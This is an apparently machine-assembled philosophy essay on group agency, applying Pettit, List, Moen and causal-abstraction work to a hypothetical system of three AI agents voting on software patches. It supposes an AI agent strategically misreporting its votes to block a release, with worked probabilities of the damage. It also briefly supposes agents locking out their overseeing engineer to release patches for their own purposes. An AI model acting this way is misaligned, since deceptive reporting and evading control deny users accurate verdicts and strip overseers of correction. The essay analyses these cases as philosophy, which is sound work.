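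A group can also hold attitudes that its voice never states. Pettit argues that if a group endorses one claim and endorses that this claim implies a second, we can expect the group to accept the second, because its members share an unspoken belief that it follows. Suppose the patch system announces that the patch corrupts files in an old format, and separately that a certain customer uses that format. If it then withholds the patch from that customer, we can reasonably say it believes the patch would harm her files, even though no message states this.

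### Avowals and pledges

Someone who merely reports an attitude and then fails to act on it can offer either of two excuses, that they were mistaken about their own mind or that they have since changed it. Pettit calls a statement that gives up the first excuse an avowal, and one that gives up both a pledge. A speaker who gives up excuses has more to lose by going back on their word, which makes their word more credible.

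Pettit argues that a group's statements about its attitudes, made through its voice, are always avowals. The voice doesn't look for evidence of what the group already thinks, so such evidence can't have misled it. If the bakery board resolves to open on Sundays and the shops stay shut, the chain can say that it changed its plans, but it can't say that it misread them. An avowal rules out that excuse, but it doesn't guarantee that the members will carry out the resolution, as the case of the disobedient managers shows.

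By this test, many statements by AI systems are only reports. Suppose a fourth agent reads the messages between A, B and C and writes users a note saying, "We judge this patch to be safe." If the fourth agent has misunderstood the messages, the system can truthfully say that the note was wrong about its verdict. The note is an avowal only if it comes from the procedure that settles the verdict, or if the other agents treat it as settling the verdict.

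A group needs more than a voice to make pledges, because it will hold to an intention only if it expects a reward for keeping its word. Pettit thinks a group can't pledge a desire any more than a belief, because a desire depends on features of the desired thing that the group can't control. The chain can pledge to buy from a certain farm, but not to keep finding the farm's flour attractive.

A system of AI agents that exists for ten minutes has little to gain from a reputation for reliability. It can write "We will repair any files this patch damages", but the prospect of being trusted later gives it no reason to follow through. The company that runs the system does have that reason, and customers who rely on the promise would sensibly treat it as the company's. A longer-lived system could perhaps make its own promises if getting something it sought depended on having kept earlier ones.

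For Pettit, this capacity makes a group agent a person in Hobbes's functional sense, one that presents itself to others as reliable and has to answer for its failures. Contract law depends on groups being able to present themselves this way and answer for their failures. Pettit distinguishes this sense from personhood as a moral status, so a company's ability to sign a lease doesn't imply that it matters morally for its own sake.

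### Who adopts the procedure?

All of this assumes that the group has adopted a procedure. Townsend's bootstrapping puzzle is that only an existing group agent seems able to adopt one. The reply mentioned earlier was that the founders can do it by acting jointly, but Townsend finds this inadequate.

He accepts that people can share a purpose without yet being a group agent. Following List and Pettit, he says that people jointly intend something if each intends that they achieve it together, each intends to do their part, each has these intentions because they believe the others do, and all of them are aware of this. These attitudes all belong to individuals, and they are enough to explain why founders who find that their votes conflict would want a remedy.

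Townsend doubts that the founders could jointly intend the remedy itself. He compares them to someone who hopes to discover by accident that their partner is unfaithful. That person can't intend to bring about the discovery, because then it wouldn't be an accident. Similarly, he argues, people who make a group rational have to serve as machinery in a larger agent, and they can't intend to play a part in which they aren't acting as agents.

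This seems to misdescribe what members do. A judge who follows a precedent she thinks is mistaken is still acting as an agent. She knows what the court requires, she could dissent or resign, and she complies for her own reasons. She could also have foreseen and intended this when she joined the court. Pettit's distinction between members and ants rests on this kind of acquiescence, and on his account no member has to stop acting as an agent.

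Townsend also argues from the straw vote, comparing a group to a person. When a person reasons, the whole person does it, not some part of their brain. Likewise, on Townsend's view, when a group checks and revises its judgments, the group itself must be reasoning, so it must already exist. But people can correct a set of answers together without first being a group agent. If three friends doing a crossword find that two of their answers clash, they can discuss which one to rub out. Founders can do the same with their first conflicting votes. They start to look like a group agent when they also settle how they will deal with such conflicts in future.

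Choosing a procedure may itself require a procedure. To vote on questions in a fixed order, the members must first decide on the order, and that decision may depend on further questions that also need an order. Townsend attributes this regress to O'Madagain and doesn't think it affects the straw vote. The regress also stops if the members settle one of these decisions without a procedure, for instance when someone suggests an order and nobody objects.

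The joint-action reply depends on a disputed view of joint action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes a rival view on which people who act together always form a group that literally has intentions. On that view, the founders already make up an agent when they adopt their procedure, so the charge of circularity applies again. The philosopher John Searle rejected the view because it implies a new group mind whenever people act together. Even if the rival view is correct, the circularity seems harmless, because a group that has one intention for one afternoon could set up a group with stable attitudes, and the procedure would still explain the stability.

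Townsend's tentative remedy is that a group becomes an agent partly because others treat it as one. Some philosophers think that people become trustworthy partly by being trusted, and a club might similarly become more organised because its bank and landlord expect consistent answers from it. Such expectations plausibly push groups to adopt a procedure, but they can't replace it. Even if everyone on the beach treated the bathers as a group agent, there would still be no fact about whether they would use the raft or the chain.

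Three AI agents given a task but no charter would have to arrive at a procedure themselves. If one proposed a straw vote and the others accepted it, understanding that it would bind them later, they would be much like the founders of a club. If all three started counting votes only because the model they run on tends to do that, they would share a procedure without having adopted it, which is closer to how ants get theirs.

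## Whether group agents are real or only a way of speaking

Someone could accept all of this about votes and voices and still deny that groups have attitudes. A, B and C have a procedure that gives consistent answers, but calling those answers "what the system believes" may be only a convenient way of speaking. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, considers whether group agency is just a fiction. List thinks it is more than that, because we can't explain what some collectives do without treating them as agents.

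### The argument from explanation

List states his argument in two premises and a conclusion:

1. To make sense of what certain organised collectives do, we have to ascribe intentional agency to them.
2. If we have to ascribe a property to something in order to explain its behaviour, we are provisionally justified in assuming that it really has the property.
3. So we are provisionally justified in assuming that these collectives really are intentional agents.

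List supports the first premise with examples from social science. Economists apply standard models of rational choice to firms, and some theorists of international relations apply them to states. These theorists often treat the Cold War, for instance, as a game between two rational players, the United States and the Soviet Union. List even suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human.

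The second premise comes from a broader principle, the "naturalistic ontological attitude", which says that we should consult our best scientific theories of a domain to find out what exists in it. Physicists need gravity and electromagnetic fields to explain certain phenomena, so we may take both to be real unless a better theory does without them or we find a special reason to doubt them. List's conclusion is provisional in the same way, and it applies only to certain organised collectives, such as firms and states.

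One worry about the second premise is that scientists also rely on assumptions they know to be false. Astronomers often treat a planet as a single point, for example, but nobody infers that planets have no width. We have a specific reason to reject that inference, because we can measure a planet's width. An opponent of group agents needs a comparable reason to doubt that such agents are real. The lack of a brain isn't one, at least for anyone who accepts that Pettit's table robot has goals.

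A more serious worry is that models of rational choice can succeed where there are no beliefs or desires to describe. Biologists use game theory to explain how tall plants grow when they compete for light, where natural selection takes the place of reasoning. These models' success with firms is therefore weak evidence that firms have attitudes. The way a firm uses information is better evidence. If a chain of bakeries learns that a rival plans to open next door, it might cut its prices, object to the building permit or sign up the best local café. It is hard to see what these responses have in common without mentioning what the chain expects and wants to prevent.

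### Could the members explain everything?

Most of the controversy is about the first premise. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, agrees that we should believe in whatever our best theories describe, but she thinks the best theory of collective behaviour describes only individuals. She has in mind the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who argues that early humans had to hunt together or starve, so they evolved the ability to pursue a common goal with a partner. Later, in groups too large for all the members to know each other, they came to follow norms that all of them knew the others knew.

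Tomasello sometimes writes of a "we" or a "group agent", which Spiegel reads as shorthand for individuals synchronising. Suppose some members of a band want to hunt hares and others antelopes, and they can't do both. A rule such as majority voting can turn their different intentions into one that they all act on, without creating an additional agent.

But Tomasello's theory doesn't compete directly with List's examples, because it explains how people became able to form a company, while an economist wants to know why a particular company raised its prices.

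Spiegel also compares group agents to the laws of thermodynamics, which describe a gas far more simply than tracking every particle would. Physicists can reduce those laws to statistical mechanics, and she expects that researchers could in principle describe collective behaviour entirely in terms of individuals. Talking about group agents would then be simpler, but she thinks that is no reason to believe they exist.

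The comparison with temperature seems to help List more than Spiegel. Physicists explain temperature by the motion of particles, but they don't conclude that gases have no temperature. Similarly, a company might really believe something even if facts about its employees fully explained that belief. List and Pettit accept that members determine what their group thinks. They say group attitudes *supervene* on members' contributions, meaning the attitudes can't differ unless the contributions do. Spiegel objects that this assumes group attitudes exist, and she is right that supervenience can't establish that they do. List and Pettit can use it only to answer the suspicion that group agents would require some mysterious extra force.

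A better reply to her is that the same group attitude can rest on many different patterns of member attitudes. Suppose agents A, B and C vote on whether a patch fixes the fault (*p*) and whether it is safe (*q*), and the system releases the patch if each point wins a majority. Each agent can accept both points, only *p*, only *q* or neither, so there are $4^3 = 64$ possible patterns. Half of them contain a majority for *p*, and half of those also contain a majority for *q*, so the system judges the patch effective and safe in 16 patterns. With seven agents, it does so in 4,096 of 16,384 patterns.

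An engineer who explains a release by listing how each agent voted is correct but includes a lot of irrelevant detail, because any of the other fifteen voting patterns would have led to the same release. "The system judged the patch effective and safe" describes what all sixteen patterns have in common.

Still, a machine that counts ballots would pass this test too. The sixteen patterns show that the group's verdict is useful to mention, but it could be useful without being a belief. To be a belief, it also has to guide what the system does across varying circumstances. Suppose the test server breaks and we can predict that the system will find another way to check *q* before a release, even though we don't know which agent will propose it or how. Then we are relying on what the system believes and wants, which we couldn't have learned from a list of votes.

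Whether this kind of prediction is indispensable seems to depend partly on who is predicting. A developer can read every message between A, B and C, so she has less need of group-level explanations than an economist studying a firm, who can't read everything its members say to each other. But her log records only what happened. To say what the system would have done with a different C, she needs either many more runs or some idea of the system's goals.

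The individualist's position also has a weakness that matters more for AI than for people. Spiegel can assume that people have intentions, so explaining a group through its members explains it through something we already understand. We can't assume this about language models, whose choices may shift with the role or wording they are given. If A, B and C had no settled intentions, Spiegel's rule would have nothing to combine, but the system might still reliably keep bad patches from its users. Ant colonies have already provided a case where the group was more consistent than its members.

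### When members misreport their judgments

Moen (2019), in *Redundant Group Agency*, argues that members' motives undermine the first premise in another way. He takes List and Pettit to hold that something is an agent if and only if we can explain and predict its behaviour better by treating it as one. Treating it as an agent helps only if it mostly believes what its evidence supports. Moen argues that groups often won't, because their members have reasons to lie.

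In his example, the members of a political party all believe that greenhouse-gas emissions cause global warming. Two-thirds of them nevertheless want the party to reject policies for reducing emissions. To make sure of this, they vote against the claim about warming as well, and the party ends up denying something that every member believes. (Their honest votes would already have been enough to stop the policies, so the lie is only a form of insurance, in case others change their minds.)

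In the patch system, a lie can change the result. Suppose A, B and C judge the patch as they did in the discursive dilemma, but A cares only about preventing its release. If the system votes only on *p* and *q*, honest votes lead to a release.

| Agent | *p*, honestly | *p*, as reported | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | No | Yes |
| System | Yes | No | Yes |

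A's lie stops the release, but it also gives the system a new belief, that the patch doesn't fix the fault. The system may now tell users that no fix exists and ask someone to write another patch, even though two of its three agents know the existing patch works.

One can estimate how much damage a habit of such lies would do. Suppose a patch fixes the fault but is unsafe, and each agent is again right 80% of the time on each point. If all of them vote honestly, the probability that the system correctly accepts *p* is

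$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896.$$

Now suppose every agent that opposes the release votes against both conditions. If it only wants to stop the release, it has nothing to lose, because an extra "no" can never cause one. An agent then votes for *p* only if it accepts both points, which has a probability of $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. The probability that the system accepts *p* falls to

$$3 \times 0.16^2 \times 0.84 + 0.16^3 \approx 0.069.$$

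About 93% of the time, up from 10%, the system would wrongly deny that the patch works. But its decisions would get slightly better, because the agents have in effect turned the procedure into a direct vote on the release, which lets fewer unsafe patches through.

Moen concludes that we should look at the members to understand such a group, and that treating the group itself as an agent is redundant. The first conclusion is good advice. An engineer who wants to know why the system denies *p* despite its own test results should find out what A was trying to achieve.

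The second half follows less easily. We can predict the system's denials quite well once we notice that it finds fault with every aspect of a patch it wants to withhold. People also reason this way. Moen himself imagines Linda, who rejects the evidence about global warming because she doesn't want to consume less. He replies that the party, unlike Linda, contains smaller agents with strategies of their own. The two beliefs do arise differently, but he doesn't deny that Linda is an agent, and it isn't clear why a belief that serves a wish should count against the party's agency but not hers.

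Moen's objection is also weaker against the version of realism List defends in his paper on AI, where successful prediction is only evidence of agency. If some state of the patch system represents the patch as useless and guides what the system tells its users, List can say the system has a false belief. A system whose states no longer responded to evidence at all would be a problem for him.

Moen allows that we can sometimes explain or predict a group's behavior by treating it as an agent. His more modest claim is that this strategy is less reliable for groups than for individuals, because groups have a source of error that individuals lack. This seems right, and it is a reason to be careful about ascribing particular beliefs to groups. For example, we could be confident that the patch system wants to avoid unsafe releases but much less confident about what it believes about the fault.

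He has another example in which nobody lies. A group gives each of two subgroups a question, then draws a conclusion from their answers, although every member rejects that conclusion. In the patch system, a team of testers might decide *p* and a team of security reviewers *q*. Each team answers yes but privately doubts the other team's answer. The system then releases a patch that every member would have withheld.

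Moen thinks that when competent members unanimously reject a claim, it is probably false, so a group that accepts it isn't responding to the facts. But in this version each team is competent only on its own question. The testers oppose the release because of an amateur opinion about security, and the reviewers because of an amateur opinion about the fault. The system relies on the expert team for each question, so its verdict may be the most reasonable one available. Someone who knew the evidence could predict the release by treating the system as a rational agent, but polling the members about it would give the wrong prediction.

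To deal with lying, List and Pettit look for procedures that are *incentive compatible*, meaning that no member can get a result they prefer by misreporting. Moen explains that a procedure is guaranteed to be incentive compatible if it meets two conditions: it settles each proposition independently of the others, and extra support for a proposition never turns the group against it. Voting on the premises violates the first condition, because the votes on *p* and *q* also settle "*p and q*". The alternative is to change what members want, so that they care about getting each premise right. Moen doubts that we can count on this with real people.

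Developers have options that political parties lack. They could ask one agent only about the fault and another only about safety, without telling either what depends on the answer. An agent that doesn't know about the release can't lie to prevent it. But it also can't foresee what its report will contribute to, so it would be less of a member in Pettit's sense and more like the courier who unwittingly works for a spy ring. A developer might prefer to keep the agents informed and have a script compare each agent's vote with its own test results.

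### Holding a group to its word

Both List and Moen write as if we were observers who decide whether to use the concept of an agent in a theory. In 2014 Pettit proposed that in practice we instead recognise group agents through interpersonal engagement, by addressing them, listening to their replies and holding them to what they have said. A customer whose bread hasn't arrived writes to the bakery chain to complain, gets a promise of a refund, and complains again if the money doesn't come. She doesn't form a hypothesis about the chain and test it.

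This partly answers Moen. Even if the managers who voted on her refund were insincere, she doesn't have to accept that as an excuse, because the chain made the promise. Pettit later counted an authorised voice and a capacity for commitment among the elements of group agency. A group with both can be answerable for a position even when few of its members sincerely hold it.

Spiegel would object that individuals always answer for what a group does in the end. She discusses the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a firm collected the data of some 87 million Facebook users without their consent. The American consumer-protection authority later fined Facebook about five billion dollars. Spiegel points out that the cost of such a fine may fall on an employee or investor who knew nothing about the data collection. She adds that even if we found it useful to hold Facebook responsible, this wouldn't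 prove that Facebook exists as an agent. That seems correct, but the unfairness of a punishment doesn't prove that Facebook isn't an agent. We could think that a company really did something and still prefer to punish its directors.

Engagement is an especially risky guide to AI systems. Suppose users of the patch system's chat window read, "We'll test the patch on older machines before you install it." That reply could come from a system whose agents now run the test, from a single language model that has learned to write "we", or from a fourth agent that chats with users and passes nothing on to the others. When a person writes "we will look into it" on a company's behalf, there is usually a company behind them, so we rarely need to check.

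The same method would miss some group agents. The AI agents behind a cyberattack wouldn't give anyone a way to talk to them, and ant colonies don't make promises. If such systems have goals, we have to infer them from what the systems do.

Engaging with the system is more informative when it goes beyond conversation. The user could come back the next day, in a new session, and ask about the test, but she would learn most by finding out whether C had run it. If her request changed C's work and the result changed the advice she got, then the part of the system she talked to had some authority over the rest. If the system has no record of the promise, she was talking to an interface, and she can hold only the company that operates it to the promise.

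### Four other verdicts on the patch system

Several accounts differ from List and Pettit's on where the boundary lies. None of them is about systems made up only of language models, so the verdicts in the table extend these accounts to such systems.

| What the account looks for | Verdict on A, B and C | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint commitment | No plural subject if the developer simply imposed the charter | The agents bind themselves to each other and object to breaches |
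| Successful interpretation | An agent, as long as treating it as one makes sense of its conduct | Conduct that nobody can make sense of |
| Human-machine integration | Doubtful for three copies with the same job | Different abilities, lasting feedback and people who control the goals |
| Synchronised individuals | No group agent | Nothing |

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert developed the first of these. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025), a paper on systems that combine people and AI, summarises her view that people who are jointly committed form a "plural subject", and that each of them is accountable to the others for keeping the commitment. Two friends walking together can qualify. If one of them walks off without a word, the other has grounds for complaint that a stranger on the same path wouldn't have.

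Gilbert's account thus counts the rescuers on the beach as a group agent more readily than Pettit's does, because they could be jointly committed to saving the child without having any plan for making further plans. It is stricter about software, because if the developer writes the charter and the agents only follow it, each of them may owe something to the developer but nothing to the others. If B shipped the patch after A had marked it unsafe, a joint commitment would entitle A to demand an explanation and oblige B to give one. A developer could program A to send the demand, but it is much harder to say whether B would then owe A anything or would just produce a reply.

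Deborah Tollefsen almost completely ignores a group's inner workings in her account. Moen quotes her as holding that organisations "really have beliefs", and that if our best efforts to make sense of something fail, we have no reason to think it is a rational agent. Her view is close to Dennett's, but she adds that when people deliberate in an organisation, they take up its point of view and set aside their own. A, B and C would do this if they asked what the charter and the shared log supported. An agent that lied about *p* to get its way would be putting its own point of view first.

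*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* proposes three criteria for a human-machine system to be a collective agent. Its components must share a unified set of goals and contribute different abilities, and their interaction must be stable enough to survive errors and changing conditions. The paper's example of a system that fails is a group of stock-trading AIs that analyse different market data and exchange information, but operate independently and have no common goal or norm. A flood-rescue team of drones and human operators is meant to meet the criteria. The drones assess the situation quickly, the operators supply moral judgment, and the team can depart from its protocol when that would save more people.

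The patch system does better than the traders on the first criterion, because its charter gives the agents a common goal. It does worse on the second if A, B and C are copies of one model running the same tests. If it exists for only ten minutes, it may also fail the third, since the paper requires persistent interaction. Pettit's account doesn't require this, and the commission on the collapsed bridge suggests he is right.

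The paper adds that a component belongs to the agent only if the system can't process information without it, so that a search engine doesn't count as part of its user's mind. Taken literally, this condition would also exclude the employees of most companies, because a company can replace any one of them. The condition is more plausible if it applies to roles. The patch system can do without C, but perhaps not without some component that tests for safety.

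The paper also says that people keep continuous control over the goals of the hybrid agents it describes. An engineer who reviewed the patches and could rewrite the charter would meet this condition. If A, B and C locked her out and went on releasing patches for their own purposes, they would no longer be a hybrid agent of this kind, although by Pettit's conditions they might be more clearly a group agent than before. So while human control is worth requiring of such a system, it is a poor test of whether the system is an agent.

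## A causal test for collective agency

Most positions in that debate depend on whether treating a group as an agent predicts what it does, but they don't include a way to check this for a particular system. Jørgensen and colleagues test this by comparing two causal models. One model describes every member separately, and the other replaces the members with a single agent that has a goal. If the simpler model correctly predicts how the group responds when something changes, they ascribe collective agency to the group.

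### A mouse on ice

A causal model consists of variables and a rule for how each one depends on others. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give the example of a mouse that stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. There is ice on the floor, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability

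$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

and if it goes left, with probability 0.30. It therefore goes right.

An ordinary causal model of this example would have variables for the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each, which represents the rule that produces its value. The mechanism behind the mouse's position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism behind its choice is its decision rule. We can then check whether one mechanism responds to another. If the cheese moves to the left and the mouse has time to learn this, the mouse's decision rule changes. If the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four, the mouse does best to aim left.

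The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. If someone moves the cheese for a single trial after the mouse has set off, the mouse can't adapt, and we can't infer from its failure whether it wants cheese.

On this approach, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly blocks water as well as anything an engineer could design, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. Similar experiments can separate goals from means. If a mouse on ice gets cheese at random, wherever it ends up, it has no reason to adapt to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

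### Best responses and trivial agents

Jørgensen and colleagues define agency relative to a utility function $U$, which gives each outcome a number. Let $c$ stand for the mechanisms of everything except the candidate agent. A decision rule $s$ is a best response if no other rule has a higher expected utility in that context:

$$s \in \arg\max_{s'} \; \mathbb{E}_{s',\,c}\,[U].$$

The candidate is an agent with utility $U$ if it gives a best response in every context, and not just in the ones that have come up so far. A mouse that goes right out of habit passes until someone moves the cheese. (The framework also allows other standards of rationality, such as responses that are only approximately best.)

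If there is no restriction on the utility function $U$, everything counts as an agent. Suppose we give a rock a utility of zero whatever happens. No behaviour would get it more than zero, so lying still is a best response. This description of the rock is never wrong, but it doesn't predict anything, because it would fit equally well if the rock moved.

To exclude such cases, Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent *non-trivial* only if its behavior differs between at least two contexts given the same observations. The rock and the program that always prints "safe" both fail this condition.

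The definition still counts some systems as non-trivial agents even though they aren't trying to achieve anything. One example is a street lamp with a timer that runs slow in cold climates. Its schedule depends on the climate, and if its utility function is constant, any schedule is a best response. Non-triviality is therefore best read as a minimum requirement. For an ascription of agency to be interesting, the utility function must also rule out some of the ways the system might have responded.

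### Two models of one system

To extend this to groups, we need to say when a model with one agent is a fair summary of a model with many. Jørgensen and colleagues use causal abstraction, which requires two translations from the many-agent model to the one-agent model. The first, $\tau$, translates states, and the second, $\omega$, translates interventions.

In the patch system, $\tau$ might turn the votes of A, B and C into a single verdict. If a developer tells all three agents that bad releases have become more costly, $\omega$ might turn this into one change, a greater aversion to bad releases on the part of the system. Write $V$ for the variables of the detailed model, $V^*$ for those of the simple one, and $y$ for an intervention on the members. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if

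$$P_{\text{detailed}}\big(\tau(V)\,;\,y\big) = P_{\text{simple}}\big(V^*\,;\,\omega(y)\big)$$

for every intervention $y$ that $\omega$ translates, including the one that changes nothing. In words, we can intervene on the members and then summarise what happens, or we can summarise the intervention and apply it to the single agent. Both routes must lead to the same probabilities. (If the members could settle into several different patterns, the two sets of possible results must match.) The abstraction is *strong* if every intervention on the simple model also corresponds to some intervention on the members.

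What the equation requires depends on the choice of $\omega$. Suppose the developer replaces C with a different model. If $\omega$ translates this as no change, the equation requires the verdicts to stay the same, much as Pettit's kinematics does. If $\omega$ translates it as a new goal for the system, the equation can hold even if the verdicts change completely.

### The actor and the critic

The pair of programs that together pursue a reward neither of them aims at is the simplest case of collective agency in this framework. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and two states of the world, 0 and 1. Let $s_a$ be the probability that action $a$ leads to state 1, and let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the probabilities of a reward in each state. An accurate critic predicts the reward for action $a$ as

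$$q_a = r_0\,(1 - s_a) + r_1\,s_a,$$

and the actor takes whichever action has the higher prediction.

For example, let $s_0 = 0.2$ and $s_1 = 0.9$, and let the probability of a reward be 10% in state 0 and 80% in state 1. The critic predicts 0.24 for action 0 and 0.73 for action 1, so the actor takes action 1. If we swap the two reward probabilities, the predictions become 0.66 and 0.17, and the actor switches to action 0.

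The actor responds to the rewards only through the critic's predictions, so if we change the rewards but hold those predictions fixed, the actor behaves the same. The critic responds to the rewards directly, but it scores as well for correctly predicting a low reward as for correctly predicting a high one.

Kenton and colleagues discuss this case because of a puzzle that the AI researcher Paul Christiano raised in 2019. Researchers had been using causal diagrams to work out what an AI system has an incentive to influence. This system tries to influence the state of the world, because that is how it gets rewards. But a diagram with only the critic as an agent, which seemed a reasonable way to draw it, implied that the system had no such incentive. Kenton and colleagues showed that the detailed diagram needs two agents, and suggested that a simpler diagram with a single reward-seeking agent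 would also be accurate.

Jørgensen and colleagues supply the missing argument for the simpler diagram. A single agent that wanted the reward would prefer action 1 exactly when

$$r_0(1-s_1) + r_1 s_1 > r_0(1-s_0) + r_1 s_0.$$

This is the same as $q_1 > q_0$, the condition under which the actor prefers action 1. The two models therefore agree however we change the rewards or the effects of the actions, and the simple one is a strong abstraction.

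However, the simple model has no variable for the critic, so the proof doesn't cover interventions on the critic. If an engineer rewired the critic to favour action 0 whatever the rewards, the pair would stop pursuing rewards, and the simple model couldn't represent the change. The pair's goal survives changes in its circumstances, but the proof doesn't establish whether it would also survive changes in the pair's parts, as Pettit requires of a group agent.

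### When a shared goal isn't enough

Jørgensen and colleagues show that members who want exactly the same thing may still not form a collective agent. Suppose A and B each have to save their test results in either an old or a new file format. Both get a utility of 1 if they both use the old format, 2 if they both use the new one, and 0 if their formats differ.

If both agents use the old format, neither can do better by switching alone, so that outcome is stable. The same is true if both use the new format. But a single agent choosing for both would always pick the new format. The detailed model, with two agents, therefore has two stable outcomes, while the simple model, with one agent, has only one, so the pair isn't a collective agent in this sense.

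The result changes if each agent expects the other to adapt to its choice. A then picks the new format because it expects B to follow, and B reasons the same way. Whether two agents form a collective agent can therefore depend on how they reason about each other, even when their goals are fixed. Jørgensen and colleagues note that this may matter especially for AI agents, because they sometimes interact with copies of themselves or can read each other's parameters.

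Agents A and B are a little like the bathers who can't choose between the raft and the chain, except that A and B agree about what would be best. A line in their charter telling them to use the new format would solve the problem.

### Parts that never respond

It would be useful to know when a group *can't* be an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove one result of this kind, their Proposition 16. They say that a part has an independent mechanism if its rule stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms. The proposition makes three assumptions:

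- the simple model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one;
- $\tau$ never merges two different observations, so everything the parts can tell apart when they decide, the single decision-maker can tell apart too;
- every part that goes into the single decision has an independent mechanism.

It follows that the single decision-maker isn't a non-trivial agent.

To see why, take any two contexts for the simple model. Because the abstraction is strong, each context corresponds to an intervention on the detailed model. The parts follow the same rules under both interventions, so they do the same things given the same observations. Since $\tau$ doesn't merge observations, the single decision-maker must also do the same things given the same observations, which is what being trivial means.

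The proof fails without the assumption about observations. Suppose a fixed script withholds patches that corrupt files and releases slow patches with a warning. If the simple model records both defects only as "problem found", and half of the problems are file corruption, the system appears to withhold half of the patches with problems. If file corruption later makes up 90% of problems, it appears to withhold 90%. Someone looking only at the simple model would think the system had become stricter, although the script had not changed.

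I don't think the proposition rules out a non-trivial agent made up of parts that work mechanically, like Pettit's ants. Neither Pettit nor Jørgensen and colleagues apply the proposition to the ants. Pettit calls an ant mechanical because it contributes without discretion, but the rule it follows could still change in response to other mechanisms. For example, experience changes which features of a nest a colony's ants prioritise, and a control policy changes when its developer retrains it for a new task.

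The two accounts disagree about systems that are versatile but fixed. Suppose someone crosses the wires of Pettit's table robot, so that it turns left whenever its program sends the command to turn right. The program keeps sending the old commands and the robot drives off the table. Pettit can still call it an agent, because it is reliable under normal conditions. Kenton and colleagues wouldn't, judging by what they say about a thermostat. If its heater starts to cool the room, the thermostat doesn't adapt, so they deny that it is an agent on its own. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so they count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They likewise treat a training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. By the same reasoning, a colony of completely inflexible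 ants might qualify only together with the evolution that shaped them.

Language-model agents are hard to classify as adaptive or non-adaptive. The model's parameters stay fixed during a task, but what an agent does depends heavily on what it reads. Suppose a developer tells C that the release tool now works differently. She can treat her message as one more observation, in which case C may still be following the same rule. Or she can treat it as how C learns that the mechanism has changed, in which case C's rule has responded to the change and the proposition doesn't apply. Both ways of modelling C seem legitimate, so the proposition is unlikely to give much reassurance about a group of language models unless someone can first justify modelling them as parts that never adapt.

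### Five countries and three ways to vote

Jørgensen and colleagues tried out their framework on simulated countries whose citizens vote on how much to pollute. Let $q_c$ be the pollution of country $c$ and $Q$ the world total. Each citizen has a utility of the form $a q_c - b q_c^2 - d Q^2$. Pollution at home brings some benefit, which tails off and eventually reverses, while pollution anywhere does harm. The simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility of the same form:

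$$U_c = A_c q_c - B_c q_c^2 - D_c Q^2.$$

One can work out what such countries would do. Each chooses $q_c$ so that a little more or less pollution wouldn't raise its utility, which means that $A_c - 2B_c q_c - 2D_c Q = 0$. Rearranging this, and then adding up the countries, gives

$$q_c = \frac{A_c}{2B_c} - \frac{D_c}{B_c}\,Q, \qquad Q = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c A_c/B_c}{1 + \sum_c D_c/B_c}.$$

Suppose two countries have $A$ equal to 8 and 4, and both have $B = 1$ and $D = 0.5$. The total is $Q = 6/2 = 3$. The first country produces $4 - 0.5 \times 3 = 2.5$ and the second produces $2 - 0.5 \times 3 = 0.5$. Neither would gain by changing its level alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

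Suppose a campaign in the first country lowers its $A$ from 8 to 6. The total falls to 2.5 and the first country's pollution to 1.75, but the second country's pollution rises to 0.75, even though none of its citizens has changed their mind. A country with a goal of this form should pollute more when the rest of the world pollutes less.

The simulation had 1,000 citizens in five countries, with 99 to 412 citizens in each. The interventions lowered citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. A neural network served as $\omega$. It learned from 1,000 interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' utilities, and the researchers then tested it on 500 new interventions. As a baseline, they predicted that each intervention would leave pollution unchanged. The errors below are average errors in predicted pollution, summed over the five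 countries.

| Voting rule | How a country decides | Single-agent model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | Maximises the sum of citizens' reported utilities, with payments that make honesty pay | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | Adopts the middle vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | Lets a randomly drawn citizen decide | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The single-agent model cuts the error by 95% for VCG and by almost 89% for median voting, but does about 9% worse than the baseline for random dictators.

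The VCG result is mainly a check on the method. A sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as one citizen's utility, so a VCG country is exactly the kind of agent the simple model describes. The remaining error of 0.062 must come from imperfect learning.

I think the random-dictator result shows that such countries have different goals each time a dictator is drawn, not that they aren't agents. After the draw, the country does exactly what its dictator wants, and the dictator has a utility function of the right form, so on each occasion the country behaves perfectly like an agent. The ratio $a/b$, which largely determines how much pollution a dictator wants, can differ by a factor of about 3.4 between two citizens of the same country, given the ranges from which the researchers drew citizens' preferences. No network could predict the draw, which also causes most of the baseline's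 large error.

A VCG country is much more stable, since replacing one citizen in even the smallest country changes its $A$ by at most 0.3 out of about 50, or 0.6%. The simulation therefore illustrates the difference between being an agent on each occasion and having stable attitudes across occasions, although the researchers didn't design it to.

### How much a good fit shows

Jørgensen and colleagues' test treats a group as a black box, so a group could pass it even if none of its states represents anything. List would therefore still want to know what happens inside the group. Jørgensen and colleagues don't claim that rational, goal-directed behaviour is all there is to agency.

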